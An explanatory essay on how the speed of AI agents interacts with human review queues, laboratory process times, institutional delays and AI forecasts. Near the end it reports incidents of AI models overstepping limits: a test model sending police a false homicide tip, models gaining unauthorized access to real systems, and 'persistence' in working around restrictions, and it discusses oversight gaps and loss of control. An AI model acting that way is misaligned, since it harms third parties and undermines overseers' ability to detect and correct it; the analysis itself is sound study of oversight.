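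Code changes that received written comments from a person became slower to complete. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from the first saved version to the merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The typical wait for a reviewer was shorter, because these figures describe only the slowest tenth and include some of the time spent coding.

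Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written waited about 15% longer for a first human review than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from that review to the merge. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so extra rework is an unlikely explanation. But the company chose which pull requests to label, and AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways the adjustment missed.

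A standard formula from queueing theory shows why delays can grow so quickly. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, and a reviewer can handle an average of $\mu$ per day, with review times that also vary at random, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes per eight-hour day. At 4.5 submissions per day, a change takes about an hour and a half on average, including the wait. At nine per day, it takes a full working day, so doubling the submissions makes the delay more than five times as long. At twelve per day, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by two changes every day. After 20 working days, a new change has 40 others ahead of it and waits four days. The reviewer still completes only ten per day, so submissions beyond that rate only lengthen the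 queue.

Evidence from a wider group of companies shows a similar pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites usage data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their review time was 91% longer. The small gain in tasks suggests that pull request counts greatly overstate how much more work got done.

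### Measuring progress in hours of human attention

When people are the bottleneck, active human time is the quantity to measure, because a reviewer's capacity depends on how much of their time each change takes. In METR's November pilot, which used this measure, Fable 5 users did as much in 4.4 active hours as Opus 4.6 users did in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

This is a speedup per hour of a person's attention. An agent's overnight run takes none of the participant's active time, so the total time to a result could fall a lot or even rise. For example, someone using Opus 4.6 might spend eight active hours and wait another four for the agent, for a total of 12 hours. With Fable 5, the same person might spend 4.4 active hours and wait 12 hours for longer runs, for a total of 16.4. The speedup in attention would be 1.8, but the result would arrive more than four hours later.

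METR had good reasons to move away from timing tasks by the clock. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR could no longer trust the results of an experiment it had begun in August 2025. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and time per task had become unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. If someone supervises three agents for three hours and each finishes one task, each task took three hours on the clock but only one hour of the person's time.

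The pilot avoids both problems because everyone had an AI model and only the person's own hours counted. However, it covered only one task, and progress on that task was easy to measure. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about work that a person must read carefully to judge.

Checking agents' work was a major concern in an exercise that METR (2026) described in March. Three people played a game in which they had models with 17 times the time horizon of those available in February. They expected agents to be able to do perhaps 200 human hours of work overnight. The players would spend all their time checking the work when a task was near the limit of the agents' ability, and understanding the results when it was well within that limit.

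The game suggested a threefold speedup for the 17-fold increase in horizon. If speedup follows a power of the horizon, the exponent is about 0.39, and each doubling of the horizon speeds up work by only 31%. These figures come from a game rather than a measurement, but they illustrate how horizons could grow much faster than a team's output.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Organizations also add delays. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, aims to decide on most standard applications for drugs with a new active ingredient within ten months of completing a 60-day initial check. If agents cut the work of preparing an application from six months to one, the total time would fall from 18 months to 13, and even instant preparation would leave 12. If every company submitted more applications, the agency would need more reviewers to keep to its present schedule.

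Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, argues that because of such constraints, AI will change society slowly. In slides for a World Bank talk, he wrote that "adoption happens at human speed". About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, which he translated into a rise in labor productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These ranges imply that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. By those numbers, making AI much faster would raise productivity less than using it for more of the working day.

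Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, which produced its full benefits only after owners reorganized the work around it. Some uses of AI may also require new laws or institutions. He also argues that slow adoption slows AI's development. Developers have already used the text available on the internet, so AI now has to learn from practical use, as self-driving cars did over decades.

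Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of the essay, notes that this argument implies slow progress, because each advance in AI would have to wait until people had widely deployed the previous one, and safety concerns, regulation and inertia would keep each deployment as slow as in the past. The post also mentions that an AI that became extremely good at programming might get around this by acquiring general skills, such as planning, that let it advance in other fields without much practical feedback.

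The argument is strongest for changes that require many organizations to act, and applies much less to what one agent can do over a weekend once someone has given it an email account or access to a company's code. People can also remove human delays from a process in several ways, each of which changes what the remaining delay protects against.

**People can delegate approval.** At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The total number of pull requests also grew 3.1-fold, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near half. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

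Quality did not suddenly drop. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and people who submitted AI-written changes did not do a disproportionate amount of repair work afterwards. But these measures can miss faults that nobody notices for months and code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues also warn that the company may have labeled mainly safer changes as AI-written.

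Human reviewers at companies that develop AI also look at less of the work when agents do more of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed one. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may have caused it.

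Review rates fell most clearly among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These people were already getting less review than others in early 2024, before agents were in use, so delegation to agents explains at most part of the difference between the groups. Public code is also an imperfect guide to what the same organizations do with their private code.

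**Agents can answer other agents.** The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84% at He and colleagues' company, so an agent that submits code there can get a response without waiting for a person. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 14% had agents assign other agents to review pull requests. Between 13 and 23% let AI post comments on its own.

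Most developers still kept a person involved. Between 39 and 46% used AI to write comments that a person then handled, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. Interviews suggested that people started using AI for reviews because the number of pull requests was growing.

These examples come from software teams, which can change their own rules. An agent that applies for a building permit can get a quick answer from another agent only if the permit authority has set one up and allowed it to decide. Otherwise, an automatic reply only confirms that the application is in the queue.

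**Organizations can let routine changes through quickly and save their reviewers for the rest.** This happened in He and colleagues' study. The time within which 90% of all merged pull requests were complete peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell because fewer changes went through careful human review. That review remained slower than before the increase, so a manager who watched only the overall figure might wrongly conclude that reviewers had caught up.

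Some developers use AI to decide what to focus on in the review queue. In the *Level Up!* survey, 25% used it to decide which changes to concentrate on and 13% to choose between pull requests. He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which kinds of change may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. The company can then choose where to save time, rather than leaving that choice to tired reviewers who approve whatever is in front of them.

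**Some work needs no outside permission.** A company improving its own AI models relies mostly on its own staff and chips, and regulators don't approve each experiment. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence that such work can speed up while the rest of the economy adapts slowly. But people at Anthropic still had to make the most important contributions, so their attention could become a bottleneck later.

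### A form that anyone could submit

An agent may not need permission to act outside its own company either. In July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model sent a tip claiming to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, which contained no description of a suspect (Anthropic's October report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

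Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid all form submissions. Anthropic's report attributes most of the incidents it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip seems to have a simpler cause. No restriction clearly covered the form, and nothing on the website stopped the model from using it.

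According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model sent the tip at about 11:30 p.m. on Saturday 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on a Wednesday in October, which would be the 7th. They then found that it had been marked as spam and never passed on to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

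Anthropic had a record of the model's action, but nobody noticed it for ten weeks. That delay mattered much more than the model's speed, and the model did not need to work for days to cause the problem. An hourly check would have found the tip much sooner but probably would not have prevented it, because sending a form takes seconds. The spam filter limited the harm in this case, though nobody had planned it as a safeguard.

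Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. A less drastic remedy is to require a person's approval before an agent submits a form. On that Saturday night, the request might have waited 33½ hours, until 9:00 on Monday, but the delay would have mattered very little for a test on random webpages.

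For ordinary work, the time lost to waiting depends on how often the agent has to ask for approval. Anthropic's usage data suggest that only 0.8% of agents' actions, or one in 125, are irreversible. An agent that acts every 14 seconds would take one about every half hour of work. If each of these needed an approval that took four hours, the agent would spend almost 90% of its time waiting, and its users would have a strong reason to let it stop asking.

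## Process times in the physical world

Some steps, such as growing a bacterial culture, take a certain time because matter has to change or move. An agent has to wait for them as long as a person does, and an organization can't drop the wait as it could an approval step. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assumed that powerful AI would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He still expected major projects in biology to have a minimum duration that more intelligence might not reduce.

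### Steps that thinking doesn't shorten

Cells multiply by copying themselves, and each copy takes time. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, grew bacteria for 24 hours to obtain a protein they needed for calibration. Heat usually speeds up chemical reactions, but it also destroys many biological molecules. The same team generally left its protein-making mixtures at 30°C for 20 hours.

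Transport takes time even over tiny distances. In still liquid, a dissolved molecule wanders at random, and the time it typically needs to cover a distance $L$ is about

$$t \approx \frac{L^2}{2D}$$

where $D$ measures how easily the molecule moves through the liquid. For a small molecule in water, $D$ is around $10^{-9}$ square meters per second, so a millimeter takes about 8 minutes and a centimeter about 14 hours. Stirring avoids most of this delay by moving the liquid itself.

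Some measurements are also slow because material has to move through the instrument. In liquid chromatography, a pump pushes a sample through a packed tube that holds some substances back longer than others, so they come out one after another. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt et al., 2026) simulates such an instrument and allows 15 minutes per sample.

A durability test can't finish until the wear has occurred. To learn whether a battery survives a thousand charges, someone has to charge it a thousand times. Engineers can speed up aging with heat or heavier loads, but the result is useful only if the harsher conditions cause the same damage as ordinary use.

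Human biology is slower still. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, so researchers need large studies to tell its effect from chance and must follow patients long enough for the difference to appear.

The table lists some of these durations in order. The ten-day figure comes from *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026). Aptamers are short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen target.

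| Step | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking a plate to mix its contents | 30 seconds | Smith and colleagues |
| Separating and measuring one chemical sample | 15 minutes, assumed | Liu and colleagues |
| Making protein in a cell extract | 20 hours | Smith and colleagues |
| Growing a bacterial culture for harvest | 24 hours | Smith and colleagues |
| Testing one round of aptamers at the bench | About 10 days | *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* |
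| Experiments on animals | Months or more | Amodei |
| Getting the COVID mRNA vaccines to approval | 9 months | Amodei |
| Following long-term health outcomes in people | Up to decades | Amodei |

### One round of a laboratory loop

In much laboratory work, someone designs an experiment, runs it, analyzes the data and uses the result to design the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories as connecting automated equipment to algorithms that choose each new experiment based on the results so far.

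Suppose a scientist needs 16 hours to design an experiment and 4 hours to analyze the results, and the experiment itself is a reaction that takes 20 hours. Suppose also that an agent does the design and analysis ten times as fast.

| Stage | Scientist | Agent | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 16 hours | 1.6 hours | 0 |
| Run | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Analysis | 4 hours | 0.4 hours | 0 |
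| Whole round | 40 hours | 22 hours | 20 hours |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |

Making two of the three stages ten times faster shortens the round by less than half. The run took half of the original round, so by Amdahl's law, speeding up the other two stages can never make the round more than twice as fast.

The ceiling of 2 applies to a comparison with a person who never stops working. The agent gains more in calendar time when the scientist works normal hours. A scientist who works eight hours a day, five days a week, would finish a little under two rounds a week, even with the reactions running overnight. The agent could finish between seven and eight, about four times as many, provided a robot or a night shift can load the samples.

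The length of the run also limits what can happen between checks. If a supervisor leaves this agent alone from 17:00 to 9:00, it will not complete even one round. Over a 64-hour weekend, it would complete two rounds and nearly finish a third, while working for less than six hours itself.

### Laboratories run with AI

In the best-documented case, a joint project of OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, Smith and colleagues tried to lower the cost of making protein without living cells, in a mixture based on the contents of broken-up bacteria. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the recipes, and software rejected any that broke the rules of the experiment. Ginkgo's robots in Boston then mixed the ingredients on plates with 384 small wells, incubated them and measured the protein.

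The system tested about 29,500 recipes in six rounds over six months, according to the paper, though its counts for each round add up to about 28,000. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published result ($698), and yielded 27% more protein per liter. The cost and yield figures come from follow-up tests in small tubes, where staff did at least some of the work by hand.

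People mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials in the automated experiments, but they also influenced the outcome in other ways. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round, they improved the cell extract and changed the DNA template, while GPT-5 received internet access, more data and a paper describing the result it had to beat. Performance then jumped, but the experiment can't show how much of the jump came from GPT-5.

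The reaction accounts for little of the six months. If all the plates in each round had incubated together for 20 hours, the six incubations would have taken five days, less than 3% of the project. The first three rounds took about 40 days each and the last three about 20, although the usual incubation time stayed the same. Most of the delay must have come from preparing, making decisions and moving hundreds of plates through shared machines, all of which people can speed up. In busy periods, plates meant to incubate for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30.

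OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences and automated laboratories as the way to remove it. The timings partly support this, since rounds could have been many times shorter, but not shorter than the incubation time.

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, gave their agent a smaller job. People prepared 28 wells, most of them testing a way to make an organic dye, and approved the limits of the campaign. The agent chose the order in which to measure the wells and interpreted the results. Its longest stretch without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results. An agent taking a step every 14 seconds on a computer could have taken more than 2,000 steps in that time.

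The agent's ranking of the ingredients matched one from conventional software, and three chemists agreed with its identification of the product. Because the researcher had asked for every well to be measured, this campaign couldn't show whether the agent made good choices when measurements were scarce. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the stored data in a simulation with limits of 1 to 28 measurements.

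In those replays, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh measurement. Measuring the wells in random order would take 14.5 measurements on average, so the agent's choices saved nearly two hours of instrument time. In campaigns with limits of 8 to 24 measurements, the agent reasoned for 10 to 24 minutes in total, while even eight measurements took two hours. A model that reasoned instantly would have saved at most a sixth of a campaign's total time.

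Random choice is an easy standard to beat, and Liu and colleagues did not test the agent against ordinary optimization software. In the one replay where the agent could measure all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well at its 21st measurement, later than random choice would on average.

In the aptamer study, agents completed three rounds of design and testing, each with about ten days of laboratory work. People ran the binding tests and sequenced the DNA. In the second and third rounds, the agents analyzed the raw counts and chose new designs without human analysis. If the agents needed an hour per round, making them ten times as fast would shorten a round by less than half a percent.

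Google has run a similar loop on a robot that handles liquids. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), the agents designed molecules, arranged the experiments, read the results and revised their plans. In one screen involving the muscle protein myoglobin, they appeared to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that it did not recognize its target. The agents changed their design rules and did better in the next round. Researchers still reviewed the sequences, checked the protocols and supervised the robot.

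Control experiments like this one also take laboratory time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new materials, works through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026) in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. Ovens and X-ray scans still take time, so the figure probably reflects running many samples at once and working through the night, rather than finishing each experiment 100 times faster. The laboratory's 2023 paper, which reported making dozens of new materials in a matter of days, later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

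### Physical skill is a separate limit

At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the work. The robots can't always reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. The delay occurs because the robots can't do what a person in the room could do in moments, not because the materials need the time.

Kwa's January note for METR allows a rough comparison between physical and software tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Anthropic's stronger Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours on METR's mostly software tasks. The coffee figure is a single estimate for an older model, and it concerns physical skill, which is a separate obstacle from process time. Even a skilled robot has to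 wait for the water to boil, and boiling it faster would not make a robot less likely to drop the cup.

Better models and robot control could raise the success rate of physical work without shortening any chemical process. Until they do, that work will often stop for human help. Mistakes can also be more serious than in software. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

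Checks before each action can prevent some of that. Liu and colleagues' software refused or deferred 12 requests during the physical campaign, including one to start a measurement before a researcher had enabled the agent and three to use an instrument that was busy or had a full queue. These checks controlled access to the instrument but did not assess whether a proposed experiment was chemically hazardous.

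### Amodei's limiting factors and how to get around them

Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where extra pilots don't help much once there are no more planes. He lists five things that can limit what more intelligence achieves:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
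- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very capable AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can today.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people restrict what anyone may do.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

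He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. To see how much each way can save, write the duration of a project as

$$T = n\,(D + R + A)$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds that must follow one another, and $D$, $R$ and $A$ are the times for design, running and analysis. A faster agent reduces $D$ and $A$. Getting around the physical wait means reducing $n$ or $R$.

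| Way around the limit | Fewer rounds? | Shorter run? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose better experiments | Yes | Usually not |
| Run many at once | Yes, if they don't depend on one another | No, and queues can lengthen it |
| Simulate | Yes, if the simulation is accurate | Only when it replaces the physical run |
| Redesign the process | Not by itself | Yes |

Running experiments in parallel can save a lot of time. At 20 hours each, Smith and colleagues' 29,500 recipes would have taken about 67 years one after another. They took six months because each plate held up to 78 recipes and each round included many plates. But each round's results informed the next, so running all the recipes in one round would have lost that guidance.

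Some of their plates were also incubated for only 6 hours, with shaking, because of instrument availability. If shaken plates give equally useful results, the round in the worked example falls from 22 hours to 8. That saves 14 hours, while making the agent's thinking instant would save two. Amodei hopes for larger changes of this type, such as tests on cells that could replace experiments on animals.

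Better choices can sometimes shorten a run too. The number of patients needed for a trial is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei cites the COVID vaccines as evidence that approval is much faster when something works very well, and thinks even their nine months could have been about two. Because aging takes decades, he would want trials of treatments for it to measure reliable early signs instead of the final outcome.

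He concludes that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He is very skeptical of fitting a century into one year, because each experiment takes time and researchers have to repeat experiments to learn what they can't deduce. A drug that takes a year from start to finish and needs a few tries would fit within his 5 to 10 years.

The estimate depends on how many of the important discoveries are held up by the lack of an idea rather than an experiment. Amodei points out that a small number of people make many of these discoveries, and that some could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He also believes that most such discoveries don't depend on one another. But examples of overlooked ideas don't show how many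 remain, and they leave out discoveries that did need 20 years of experiments.

Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because it treats human failings and current institutions as tighter limits than he does. On that view, even a laboratory that cut every $R$ to a few hours would soon be waiting for people again.

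### How fast automated industry could grow

Factories and power stations have process times too, and these would limit how quickly AI could expand its own physical resources. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Binder assumed that AI could do any human cognitive work but that there would be no other new technology.

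The estimate uses 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Today, the number of available workers limits how many new factories an economy can use. An economy that could also manufacture its workers could put nearly all its output into more machines, and the tables show how quickly it could then copy itself. Binder found that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included.

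A simple model shows why construction time matters. Let $g_0$ be the yearly growth rate if new factories started producing at once, and let each one take $\ell$ years to build. Today's growth then comes from the smaller economy of $\ell$ years ago, so the actual rate $g$ satisfies

$$g = g_0\,e^{-g\ell}$$

A one-year construction time would lengthen the doubling time of output from one year to about 19 months, or from about four months to nearly ten. The faster an economy could grow without the delay, the more the delay slows its growth.

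Binder's series then considers changes in production methods. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* gives a central range of four to eight months per doubling, partly because it assumes cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long. In *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with the research group Forethought, Binder discussed why such disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy and how thermodynamics limits growth.

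These are maximum rates for an economy that is already automated and reinvests nearly all its output. Binder expects that, starting from today's industry with few suitable robots, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Reinvesting only half of output would give a doubling time of 20 months, and avoiding fossil fuels would make it closer to two years than one. If machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the people freed from those tasks could do the remaining one until production had grown about twentyfold.

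The weakest part of Binder's argument is its starting assumption that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. Binder reasons that people have long done skilled physical work through remote-controlled machines. The coffee estimate and the A-Lab's night-time repairs suggest that AI's ability to operate robots was still some way off in early and mid-2026. It could improve quickly, as software skills have, but the power stations would still take years to build. Time horizons would double about 13 times at their recent pace in the four years before electricity generation first doubled.

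## How forecasts and risk assessments treat speed

Writers imagined very fast AI long before anyone could measure an agent's speed. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "speed superintelligence". Pablo's short reference entry, *Speed superintelligence*, describes this as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example was a computer emulation of a whole brain. According to the passage, which the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

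These examples involve only reading, thinking and writing, so none of the time is spent waiting. A thesis that needed a year of experiments would still take a year. Bostrom did note that the outside world would not speed up, and that to such a mind a dropped teacup would seem to fall for hours.

A fast mind also differs from many ordinary ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post about the book, points out that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. The fast searcher would still have to wait for pages to load.

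### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

Later forecasts give figures for both the speed of AI agents and the number of copies. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario about a fictional company that uses its own AI models to speed up AI research. Its "progress multiplier" is how many times faster algorithmic progress (finding better ways to turn compute into capability) goes with AI than it would with people alone. The multiplier includes the time experiments take to run.

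| Date in the scenario | Copies | Speed relative to humans | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | 4 |
| June 2027 | 250,000 | Not stated | 10 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 | About 50 | About 50 |

In March, the copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast. That is the labor of 1.5 million such coders at normal speed, yet research speeds up only fourfold. By June, algorithms improve ten times as fast as usual, but overall AI progress is only about five times as fast, because half of it normally comes from growth in compute, which has not sped up.

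*Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), defines the speed of 30 as finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, not as thinking or writing 30 times as fast. With the extra copies, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a speedup of about 100 in coding but only 5 in research, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. By the formula for wall-clock time, those two figures imply that coding agents can't shorten about a fifth of the original research time.

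The September figures are harder to reconcile with the formula. If agents are 50 times as fast but just 2% of the original research time is spent on waits they can't shorten, the overall speedup is 25, not 50. In the scenario, the company is heavily short of compute for experiments at that point, so the rest of the gain has to come from choosing better experiments and running more of them at once.

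*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* refers in its title to the general objection that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. A possible reply is that an AI counts as a superhuman researcher only once its weakest research skill is superhuman, so no missing skill can hold it back. This doesn't address experiments that take a fixed time. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers for later milestones rise to 25, 250 and finally 2,000. At 2,000, a year of human-only progress would take less than four and a half hours, which leaves little time for any long training job. They acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment.

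### Where the copies and speeds come from

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) derives the numbers of copies and their thinking speeds from a hardware calculation. It assumes that the leading company spends 6% of its compute on running AI researchers, and that memory bandwidth limits how fast they write. The company can run fewer copies to make each one faster. On a thousand future chips, a model with 10 trillion weights could run as 440,000 copies writing 45 tokens per second each, or as 1,000 copies writing 1,350 each. Each copy in the second arrangement is 30 times as fast, but together they produce about a fifteenth as much text.

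Dean takes human thinking speed to be ten words per second. By that standard, an ordinary model writing 100 tokens per second already thinks about 7.5 times as fast as a person. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, at up to 750 tokens per second, would think up to about 56 times as fast, which is more than the scenario's figure of 50 times for September 2027.

But how fast an agent thinks is different from how fast it completes tasks. Agents were measured at only 3 to 10 times human speed on self-contained software tasks, and their inferred speed was 0.2 to 2 times that of people who maintain the code. Both are far below the forecast of working 30 times as fast as a company's best coder.

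### Revisions up to November 2026

The forecasts have moved in both directions since then. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for AI that matches a company's best coder and works much faster and more cheaply. In December they replaced their forecasting model. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

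METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically, which puts it five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this by November below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

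The update's headline figures measure the pace of research rather than the speed of an agent. It describes AI researchers as superhuman roughly when a company would rather keep them and no people than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This description has no speed requirement, whereas the 2025 definition required agents to be 30 times as fast as people. The change is probably an improvement, since a company cares about results and a slow agent with excellent judgment could be worth more than a fast one.

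Limits on speed affect the forecast indirectly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, by Davidson and Epoch AI, in which research depends on the share of tasks automated, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI. For the November update, Lifland and colleagues kept their own model and selected the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. This gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

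Selecting futures this way probably favors those in which bottlenecks have been weak so far. It provides much less evidence about later bottlenecks, because the estimates in the dispute over compute imply similar early acceleration but very different upper limits.

### The case that speed makes loss of control more likely

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer stop or correct them. The argument about speed has three premises: a project that could cause loss of control takes many steps, each depending on earlier ones; fast agents finish those steps in little clock time; and people notice too late to intervene.

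The most serious cases plausibly do require a long chain of steps. An agent can send a false police tip in seconds, but permanently escaping human control would presumably take months or years of skilled work, with many steps that build on earlier ones. Extra copies would help only with the parts that agents could do in parallel. Speed matters separately from the number of agents because it also shortens the steps that depend on each other.

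A person works about 2,000 hours a year. An agent with a speed ratio of 10 and no waits would do that much work in a little over eight days. At a ratio of 50 it would need 40 hours, so supervisors who expect to see a project develop over months might have less than two days.

Late detection has the most evidence behind it. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what an AI does in one. If "several" means three, a team checking everything in order would be twenty days of work behind after a month. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Faster automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions to review per day, and laws and institutions may not speed up with them. A footnote to *AI 2027* calls the difficulty of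 keeping up the primary concern of safety researchers who worry about automated AI research.

Detecting an incident can take months even when a company keeps records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case in August, about seven months after it happened, while preparing material for METR.

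Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as severe. A person spending two minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 150 working years, so at this scale people can only notice what software has already picked out.

### The case that waits and errors protect people

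A project that needs money, equipment, other people's cooperation or large training jobs has to wait for them, so it can't move as fast as an agent can think. The next table shows how large a project, in human hours, an agent could finish unsupervised over a 64-hour weekend.

| Speed ratio | No waits | 5% waiting | 20% waiting | 50% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 192 | 175 | 137 | 96 |
| 10 | 640 | 441 | 229 | 116 |
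| 50 | 3,200 | 928 | 296 | 125 |
| Instant work | No limit | 1,280 | 320 | 128 |

If an agent works 50 times as fast as a human instead of 10 times, the largest project it can finish in a given period becomes five times as big, provided the work involves no waiting. If a fifth of the human time is waiting that the agent can't shorten, the largest project grows by only about 30%. With that much waiting, a project that takes a human 2,000 hours would take the agent 18 days, even at 50 times human speed.

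When a project has to wait for a person, that person may also notice a problem. If it has to pass through people 20 times, and each person independently has a 10% chance of spotting a problem, the chance that nobody does is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A faster agent doesn't reduce the number of these contacts. But the 12% figure holds only if the checks are independent. If all 20 requests go to one tired reviewer who approves anything that looks routine, the chance that the problem goes unnoticed could be much closer to 90%.

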